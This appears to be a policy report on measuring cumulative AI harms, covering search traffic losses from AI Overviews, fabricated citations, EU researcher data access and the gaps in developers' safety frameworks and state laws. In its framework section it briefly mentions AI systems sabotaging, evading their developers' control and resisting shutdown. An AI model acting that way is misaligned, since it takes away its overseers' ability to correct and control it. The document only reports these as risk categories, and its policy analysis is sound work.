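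The average English article in the German comparison received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before Overviews launched and 3,559 in the eight months from May, a fall of 15.7%. The German articles, which had no Overviews, lost 10.8%. The English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and the German articles kept 89.2%, so the estimated effect of Overviews is 0.843 ÷ 0.892 − 1, or about −5.5%. Attributing the whole fall in English visits to Overviews would make the effect look nearly three times as large. The French comparison gives an estimate of −4.8%.

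The effect was probably larger on people who could see the Overviews. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and if the whole loss occurred there, American visits from search fell by about 14%. Like the comparisons of occupations, the method misses any effect AI had equally on both groups, such as chatbots drawing away both German and American readers.

The 5% may also be an overestimate. The "before" period covers only five months, from December to April, so it doesn't include a summer. If Americans cut back on Wikipedia over the summer holidays more than Germans and French people do, part of the 5% is due to different school calendars.

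Commercial publishers report bigger losses, but the evidence is weaker. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association, in which the median premium publisher's visits from Google search were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The survey has no baseline for how visits would have changed without AI Overviews. The same paper mentions a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Such cases show how bad the damage can get, but people hear about them because they are extreme.

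Some sites have gained. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe research that found more comments and commenters on the discussion site Reddit after Overviews arrived, perhaps because Overviews cite Reddit so often. They also note that publishers once feared losing readers to news aggregators such as Google News, but most studies found that aggregators sent them readers. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell. Unlike aggregators, which mostly give people a reason to click, Overviews often remove that reason.

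Two studies that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found that people took part less and asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT launched. To measure the harm, an analyst should count questions that have no close match in the archive, rather than all questions. If a chatbot answers a new question in a private conversation, the next programmer with the same problem has no public answer to find, whereas nobody else loses anything if it answers a question the forum has already settled.

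All these counts have to exclude bots, including those that collect text for AI companies. Suppose a site has 1 million visits from people and 100,000 from bots. A year later it has 900,000 from people and 250,000 from bots. Total traffic has grown by about 5%, even though visits from people have fallen by 10%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used a Wikipedia series that counts only people arriving from search engines. Many publishers' figures exclude bots less reliably.

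### Fewer visits and what people know

Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol learns the same thing from a correct AI summary as from Wikipedia. A fall in visits directly measures the attention a site has lost, and it may reduce the site's income, but it does not show that anyone knows less.

To measure what people learn from their searches, a researcher could repeat the Overviews experiment and give participants a short quiz on the topics they searched for. If the groups did equally well, any harm would have to come later, from the loss of reporting that publishers could no longer afford. If the group with Overviews did better, that would be a benefit to record alongside the publishers' losses.

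The number of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) made during an election doesn't show how many voters saw them. A thousand deepfakes with fifty viewers each reach at most 50,000 voters, while one that television channels repeat may reach millions. To measure harm, researchers have to ask a sample of voters what they saw and whether they believed it. A finding that hardly anyone saw a fake would be good evidence against a large effect at that election.

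AI fact-checking could improve people's judgement, depending on how accurately they would judge claims without it. If people always follow a tool that judges 90% of claims correctly, their accuracy rises if they would have got 70% right on their own, but falls on easier claims where they would have got 95% right. A trial should therefore give the tool to some people chosen at random and compare how many claims people with and without it judge correctly, using the kinds of claims they come across in daily life.

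### How much of the web AI writes

Estimates of the share of new web pages written by AI depend on the accuracy of the detector used. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI writes 10% of new pages, the detector flags 13.5% of all new pages (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05), and people wrote a third of those flagged.

An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total:

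true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. The correction works only for the total and can't identify which pages AI wrote, so a regulator shouldn't use it to accuse a particular site.

The error rates also change. If newer models write more like people and the catch rate falls to 60%, the detector would flag about 13% of pages when AI's true share is 15%. The indicator would look flat even though AI's share had grown by half. Pages that a person drafted and a model rewrote are a further problem, because whether they count as AI-written depends on the definition someone chooses.

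Analysts can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the detector on pages from before ChatGPT's launch, since people wrote nearly all of those. To estimate the catch rate, they need fresh samples from current models every few months. Even then, the share of pages says little about what people read. AI could write half of all new pages and attract almost no visitors, so analysts should also weight pages by visits. (An unweighted share is still useful for anyone worried about model collapse, since training data includes pages that nobody reads.)

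### References to papers that don't exist

A made-up reference is easier to identify than AI-written prose because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in two large databases, cleaned up the titles they couldn't find and tried again, then searched Google Scholar for those still missing.

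Some real references always fail such a search, for instance because of a garbled title. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and attributed only the increase since then to AI. By August 2025 that increase amounted to 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. They estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

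The rise in invented references is much closer to a purely cumulative harm than the loss of clicks is. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from many papers with a small proportion of bad references, and very little from papers full of them. An author who lets one invented reference through does little damage, as does the journal that misses it.

Moderators and journals caught few of the invented references. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still there when journals published the papers.

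*Fabricated citations*, a research letter in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, reports that one biomedical paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was one in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In total, the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references that it could verify. The University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's institution, describes the work in *International AI-assisted audit*.

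The Lancet letter and Zhao's team report the same trend in fabricated references but very different rates. In early 2026, the Lancet team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.015% of references, about an eighteenth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central a few months earlier.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team checked. The Lancet team left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper often won't have one. The team also checked how many of its flagged references were fabricated (91%), but not how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if authors now cite more real material that the databases don't cover. One in 277 is therefore best treated as a rough minimum, and the tenfold rise since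 2023 as the more reliable finding.

Neither team can be certain that AI is the cause, because paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent references. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence of AI's role, because invented references are more common in fields, and in individual papers, where the writing shows more signs of AI use. The Lancet team attributes the sharp rise from mid-2024 to the delay between submitting a paper and publishing it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rise on preprint servers, where papers appear much sooner, also became steepest then. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI tools that search the web and compile references may explain the steeper rise.

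A paper's conclusion can be true even if one of its references is invented, and careless citation predates AI. Reviews cited in the Lancet paper found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals. But readers can often trace a reference despite a wrong page number, which is impossible if the study never took place.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, such as citations to cases that don't exist. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By November 2026 it held more than 2,000, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). About 1,300 decisions were added in those eleven months,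 compared with about 640 dating from 2025, though some of the additions may be older decisions found late.

The database counts decisions, so a fake citation enters it only if somebody notices the fake and a judge writes about it. If judges caught one fake in ten in 2025 and one in five in 2026, the count would double with no change in what people filed. The count also can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI and contained no errors. Trackers also differ in what they count as a case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones in its total, which reached 100 in October 2026.

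A court system could get a much better figure by checking every citation in 1,000 randomly chosen filings each year. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, already offers free tools for checking citations against court records.

Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. Without AI, some would have filed nothing or something worse. A regulator should record that possible benefit too, perhaps by comparing how often such people won or settled before and after they began using AI. Paying for specialist software doesn't remove the risk of errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test in which AI legal research tools that look up real documents still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time.

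### Who holds the data

In September 2025 a US judge, Amit Mehta, refused to make Google let publishers keep their work out of its AI products. He did not doubt that publishers faced difficulties, but wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it", and noted that no publisher had testified. Google itself held the best evidence of those difficulties.

Agarwal and Sen got round this by recruiting their own users, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan by studying a site that publishes its figures. Both approaches work, but the first covers a thousand people for two weeks and the second covers one unusual website. Outside researchers have also lost access to social media data. X, formerly Twitter, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

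Google has begun testing reports that show website owners how visible they are in its AI features, according to *Google Tests AI Search Data, UK Requires Opt Out* (Southern, 2026). These reports should help individual publishers, but a publisher can't work out the total for all publishers from its own figures alone. Someone outside Google would need access to data on all searches to do that, and EU law now provides a way to get it.

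### Article 40, step by step

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its Article 40 lets researchers obtain data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU in order to study "systemic risks". In the DSA's sense, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or media pluralism. Access to a company's internal data works as follows:

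1. The researcher first checks whether public data would be enough. If so, she applies directly to the company under Article 40(12), for example for a feed of public posts.
2. For internal data she applies under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. She can use the one in her own country or the one where the company has its EU base. She doesn't have to live in the EU.
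3. She has to meet seven conditions, which Ireland's regulator lists in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding, be able to keep the data secure, ask only for data and periods that the research needs, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and promise to publish the results free of charge.
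4. The regulator in the company's home country makes the decision, which takes about 80 working days. For most large services that is Coimisiún na Meán. It can refuse an applicant who doesn't meet the conditions.
5. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. The company can appeal on the ground that the researcher has no right to any data, or ask the regulator to amend the request. If the company objects that the data would reveal commercial secrets, the regulator can mediate.
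6. The two sides sign an agreement and the researcher gets access, which the regulator can withdraw if she breaks the terms.

This procedure is better suited to studying one large company than a cumulative harm. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report from a conference on search engines, says that researchers who want to compare several services must apply separately for each. Thirty AI products with a million users each would all fall below the threshold, even if their combined effect were large. The procedure will, however, cover ChatGPT from January 2027, when its duties as a very large search engine begin.

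### AlgorithmWatch's request, and what researchers have received

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research and advocacy group in Germany, was among the first to apply. It had filed a request about chatbots and the European elections in February 2024, the month when the access rules should have started, but delays in implementing them held up Article 40(4) for another 20 months. When the rules took effect at the end of October 2025, the group asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview. It sent the request to the German regulator, as it explains in AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

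AlgorithmWatch's tests show why outsiders need more than occasional checks. In September 2025 the group easily got Overviews on German politics, several of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. A few weeks later, such Overviews were rarer. AlgorithmWatch and other organisations had filed a complaint, but the group couldn't tell whether Google had changed the product in response or for some other reason.

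AlgorithmWatch has not reported receiving any data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Overviews, but it links to an AlgorithmWatch announcement that describes only a request. Twelve days after that article appeared, Bruns reported from a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, that regulators had not yet approved any applications under Article 40(4). Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

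One refusal shows how demanding the process is. On the day the application portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Nearly four months later they learned that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they were researchers, although they worked full time at Dutch universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. In *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) they accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, though a small non-profit may have neither.

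Requests for public data have produced more, but the results vary by platform. Bruns notes in another conference report that TikTok has approved about three-quarters of the applications it received, while X has rejected about three-quarters. The Commission has fined X for breaking the rules on public data.

Even if AlgorithmWatch gets everything it asked for, the figures will need a baseline. Comparing searches with and without Overviews would have the same weakness as Pew's comparison. Companies constantly run experiments that show a feature to some users and not to others, and those results would be far more informative. Researchers have asked for access to them under the DSA. France could be another baseline, because it was the only EU country without Overviews in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

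### A small set of indicators for the United States

The United States has the best starting figures, although several still need collecting. The table pairs most indicators with a second condition because a single figure is too easy to misread. The thresholds are suggestions, and a regulator should set its own before the data arrive so that nobody can choose them to fit the result.

| Function | Indicator | Starting point | Reading that would count as erosion |
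| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produce | Reporters employed by local news organisations | To collect from payroll records | Falls by 5% a year for two years, and the number of original local stories falls too |
| Find | Clicks per search, with Overviews removed and with Overviews shown | 0.62 and 0.37 (Agarwal and Sen, early 2026) | The gap persists, and people who see Overviews do worse on a quiz about what they looked up |
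| Judge | Biomedical papers with a fabricated reference | One in 277 across all countries, early 2026; US share to collect | Still rising a year after most journals start automatic checks |
| Judge | Court filings that cite a non-existent case, in a random sample of 1,000 | To collect | Rises in two yearly samples in a row |
| Pay | Visits from search, and total income, at a fixed group of publishers | Median visits down 10% in mid-2025 (Digital Content Next) | Both fall, and income falls most at the publishers that relied most on search |

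If clicks keep falling while quiz scores, local reporting and publishers' income stay steady, Overviews will have changed how Americans look things up without much reducing what they can find out. If income and local reporting fall first, quiz scores may stay high for years, because people can still look up what reporters have already written.

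## Checking what companies' safety commitments cover

Once a regulator has evidence of a cumulative harm, such as a fall in hiring of beginners or in visits to news sites, it needs to know whether anyone has already promised to do something about it. Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the company watches for and what it will do about them. Four questions show how much such a document covers:

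- Which harms does it name?
- Whose conduct does it count?
- What level of harm or risk prompts action?
- Who checks that the company does what it promised?

A commitment to address the loss of visits to news sites, for example, would have to name that loss, count the visits that all thirty products remove, set a threshold for the total, and assign someone who can see that total to check it. A commitment that lacks any of these may still be useful, but the regulator can't rely on it to limit the harm.

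### Four developers' frameworks

Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to severe harm, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. For Meta, this section considers the February 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework*.

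| Developer | Harms named | Level that prompts action | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research that moves too fast to control | Capability thresholds, one of which also depends on how heavily people rely on the system | Executives decide; outside reviewers in some cases |
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | "High" and "Critical" capability | An internal group advises, executives decide, a board committee oversees |
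| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | "Critical capability levels" | An internal body; some outside testing |
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Internal review |

None of the four mentions the loss of entry-level jobs or of publishers' income. The nearest category is harmful manipulation, which Google added in 2025 and defined as the misuse of models with powerful manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). That definition would cover a government that used a model to mislead voters, but not thirty search assistants that each gave a few people the wrong name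 for the German chancellor, because nobody is misusing the assistants and no single one changes beliefs substantially.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track exclude most slow harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Mass unemployment could cause that much economic damage. But a tracked harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A fall in hiring over five years would not qualify, because it is gradual and a government could counter it with training or wage subsidies.

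Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly, in an ordinary sense that includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and a footnote separates this from the narrower definitions in laws such as California's. Many small disruptions could destabilise a global system, as Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario describes. However, the policy's thresholds don't address that possibility, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar division, listing workforce transition and deepfakes in its public policy agenda under a heading separate from safety.

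The companies' commitments also cover only their own conduct. In some circumstances, Anthropic will assess what its competitors do, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely, according to the document tracker ConductAtlas. Neither company promises to keep the total harm from all actors below any set level, and neither could do so alone.

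Cumulative harm depends on how much people use a model, so a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do, is a poor fit even when a company lists the right harm. A model could remain equally good at answering complaints for a year while the number of insurers using it grew from ten to a hundred. A company can, however, write a threshold that depends partly on use. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets.

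Thresholds do prompt companies to act on the harms they cover. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names it as the first model the company has rated Critical, which required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, so the response was more than symbolic. But OpenAI's commitments are still changing, which makes them harder for a regulator to check. The same events led the company to start rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices as still in progress.

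Companies mostly check their own safety commitments. Anthropic has the strongest written commitment to outside review. It must obtain a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. The company's oversight trust can also request a review. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records that the company had outside groups test its latest model. These arrangements make each company's account of its own models more reliable, but a reviewer who sees only one company's files can't assess the combined effects of many companies' models.

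### How independent researchers score the frameworks

In a study for the non-profit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

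A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the twelve companies could do much better by adopting practices that others already use. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20% respectively. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

Two of the weaknesses matter especially for cumulative harm. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and such a search is one way a company could add a slow harm to its list of risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of them use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without quantifying them, so nobody can add the companies' limits together.

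Stelling and colleagues scored only whether commitments were present on paper, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The benchmark comes from earlier work by some of the same people, and readers who doubt that nuclear power is a good model for AI will give the percentages less weight. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version added the risk reports and dropped a promise, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

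Even a perfect score would not mean that a framework covered cumulative harm. The 65 criteria measure how well one company manages its own risks, so a developer could meet all of them without addressing the other nine developers.

In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) surveyed 32 laws, standards and company policies and found that none set an enforceable numerical limit on total job losses. The EU's AI Act treats software that selects job applicants as high-risk, but a firm can comply fully and still eliminate thousands of jobs. Kandasamy is proposing his own measure to fill this gap, so he has a reason to emphasise it. It is also easier to show that no limit exists than to show that one is needed. Few countries legally limit job losses from any technology, and some would say they are right not to. The survey is good evidence that nobody has taken on this duty, but it doesn't show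 whether the numerical limit he wants would work.

### Three state laws built on the frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The law gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

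The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". During that incident the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
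- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If AI agents ran 400,000 scams without supervision and took an average of $3,000 from each victim, the total loss of $1.2 billion would exceed the threshold, but no single scam would come near it. A court might treat one linked campaign as one incident, but that interpretation would not cover the same losses if hundreds of unconnected criminals had caused them using models from ten developers.

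Job losses fall outside the definition for two other reasons. Lost pay isn't damage to property, and a model that settles an insurance complaint does none of the three things on the list. The total loss could still be large. If each of the 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 cost a worker $20,000 in pay, the total would be about $2.8 billion. Deleting the words "single incident" would extend the definition to the scams but not to these job losses.

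The wording makes sense because SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and that deadline has to run from a specific event. A decline in hiring has no identifiable start date.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered only harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and only if they came about through weapons of mass destruction or through acts by a model that would be crimes if a person committed them. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

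Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, has the strongest requirements of the three for outside checks. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could discover that a developer had ignored its own framework, but would have no reason to ask about a harm that the framework left out.

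All three laws assess each developer's conduct separately, and they cover only large developers. The makers of thirty small search products would have no obligations under any of them, and neither would an insurer that replaced its call centre with AI. SB 53 does require some information to be combined across companies, but only about incidents. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report, with names removed.

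### Two calculations

Suppose ten developers each accept a 0.5% chance per year that their models will cause a certain disaster, and that the ten chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes it in a given year is

1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%

Every developer has kept its yearly risk within a limit of 0.5%, but the public faces a combined yearly risk of nearly 5%. Over ten years, the combined risk rises to about 39%. To hold the combined yearly risk at 0.5%, each developer would have to keep its own near 0.05%.

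The yearly chance of a disaster depends on whether the models fail independently. If all ten models shared one flaw, so that either all of them failed or none did, the chance would be only 0.5%, but all ten systems would then fail together. Any real harm probably falls somewhere between full independence and a fully shared flaw, and no developer can find out where from its own tests.

The second calculation concerns a limit on each release. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk that already exists. Ten developers release one model each, and each adds exactly 5% to the level left by the last. The risk ends at

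1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times its starting level, or 63% higher. A risk of 1% has become 1.63%, and every release passed the test. The permitted step grows too. By the tenth release, 5% of the current risk is about 1.55 times as large as it was at the first.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the limit were 5% above the risk before the first release, the second release would bring the total increase to 10.25% and fail. That may seem unfair to the second developer, who did nothing the first didn't, and it raises the problem of how to divide the permitted increase among developers, but at least someone would notice the total.

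The two calculations show only that the total risk can grow even if each company stays within its limit. They are not forecasts. New models often replace old ones, and some are safer than those they replace. If defences improve along with the models, the risk might fall with every release.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all include it in their frameworks, in rather different ways.

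Anthropic defines a marginal-risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies on such an argument while risk across the industry is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the oversight trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

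OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it must say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that under this policy OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium".

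Meta's clause is in the threshold itself, which a model meets only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe. If another company's model would already enable the same catastrophe, the threshold isn't met.

There are serious arguments for such clauses. If nine models already explain how to break into a certain kind of computer, withholding a tenth protects almost nobody and denies honest users its other uses. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive also has to judge what would change if the company acted differently, and marginal analysis is the correct way to do that.

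That answer becomes a problem when every developer gives it. In the example with ten models, withdrawing any one of them changes nothing, so each developer's marginal risk is zero. These marginal risks add up to zero, even though the harm would disappear if all ten developers withdrew their models.

Comparison with rivals can also lower standards gradually. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a competitor's blocked 50, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to block only 60 and still be more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should limit such a drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the condition. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. The companies also have limited information about each other, and Anthropic concedes that it will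 often be unable to tell which of its competitor-related commitments applies.

Marginal-risk clauses are reasonable rules for a company's own decisions, as long as nobody mistakes them for a limit on total risk. A regulator could ask any developer that relies on one to report numerical estimates of the total risk and of its own contribution, both measured against a baseline that stays fixed for several years. Anthropic's clause already calls for much of this reasoning, but not for figures that can be compared across companies.

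Some developers now ask for common rules. Anthropic writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. These proposals mainly concern dangerous capabilities rather than lost jobs or lost readers.

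### Should the frameworks be narrow?

Many people would reply that the frameworks are narrow for good reasons and that a regulator should leave them that way, because a company should answer only for what it controls. OpenAI can refuse to help somebody make a weapon, but it can't decide how many entry-level workers an insurer hires. It would also be odd for it to try, since few voters have asked AI companies to manage the labour market.

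In *ASTRA*, a risk framework for India, Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues (2026) count a problem as an AI safety risk if deploying a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Bias in a lending model meets this test. They put labour market disruption, digital addiction and the decline of people's thinking skills in a separate category of systemic risks, meaning broad risks to society that technical changes alone cannot solve. They accept that these may be among the most serious threats from AI, but leave them out because the framework is about problems that developers can fix.

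The test is useful, although it gives less clear answers than they suggest. A new version of Google's AI Overviews with shorter summaries and more prominent links might well send some readers back to publishers. A chatbot could remind people to take breaks. For harms like these, the company can solve part of the problem by releasing a new version.

The better argument for keeping commitments narrow is that broad ones are harder to verify. If a developer promised to "protect the information ecosystem", nobody could say whether it had succeeded, and the company could claim credit for improvements it did not cause. Stelling and colleagues find that even current frameworks, which cover only a few dangers, are often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. Covering more dangers would probably make this worse. Anthropic gives a related reason for its policy's limited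 scope, saying it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

In April 2025, these arguments led OpenAI to remove persuasion from the dangers that its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, and that it would rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that many aspects of persuasion do need a response from society, but that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

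A company can still have something to do about a harm that needs a public response. There is a strong case for keeping promises about outcomes, such as the number of jobs, out of companies' safety frameworks. That case is weak when applied to promises to measure and report what happens inside a company's own products, because the company controls this completely and an auditor can check it.

### Dividing the work between companies and public bodies

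Developers have usage data that nobody else can collect, and published usage indices show what sharing it could look like. Developers also know about product changes before they happen. A developer that plans to let its model approve refunds without a person could tell the labour agency two months ahead, so the agency could start collecting hiring figures before the change instead of trying to reconstruct them later. Developers can also run randomised experiments on their own features, which outsiders can do only on a small scale.

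A public body has to add up the companies' figures, because rivals won't readily share usage data with each other and competition law may limit what they can share. It also has to remove double counting, since a bank, the firm that built its chatbot and the developer of the underlying model may all report the same complaints.

The baseline should be public, because a company that chooses its own can pick one that makes it look good. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Most of the companies that build products on those developers' models, or use the models to replace staff, have no such framework, and only a legislature can bind companies that have made no commitments.

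The work should then flow back to the companies. For entry-level jobs in customer service, it could go like this:

1. Every quarter, developers above a certain size report how many customer contacts their models handled without an employee. They also give notice of changes likely to raise that number sharply.
2. Large employers report how many people without experience they hired.
3. The labour agency removes double counting, adds up the figures and compares hiring with a baseline. It publishes the result, including a finding of no effect if that is what it gets.
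4. If the agency finds that AI explains a material part of a fall in hiring, the law requires each developer to add specific duties to its framework. These might be monthly reports, or a controlled comparison before a major release. Employers get duties of their own, since they decide whom to hire.
5. An independent auditor checks whether each company performed its duties. She doesn't have to judge whether the company saved any jobs.
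6. The agency measures again after a year and proposes dropping the duties that taught it nothing.

Companies may resist the fourth step, and some might collect less data if they expected the data to lead to new obligations. A fixed reporting form would help, because a developer couldn't avoid a duty by not collecting the data.

Something like the fourth step has probably happened already. A year after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its Frontier Governance Framework included a heading for harmful manipulation. OpenAI (2026) says it wrote the new document to show how its practices align with legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice, which names harmful manipulation as a risk. Most likely, a public rule led the company to restore a harm it had removed from its list.

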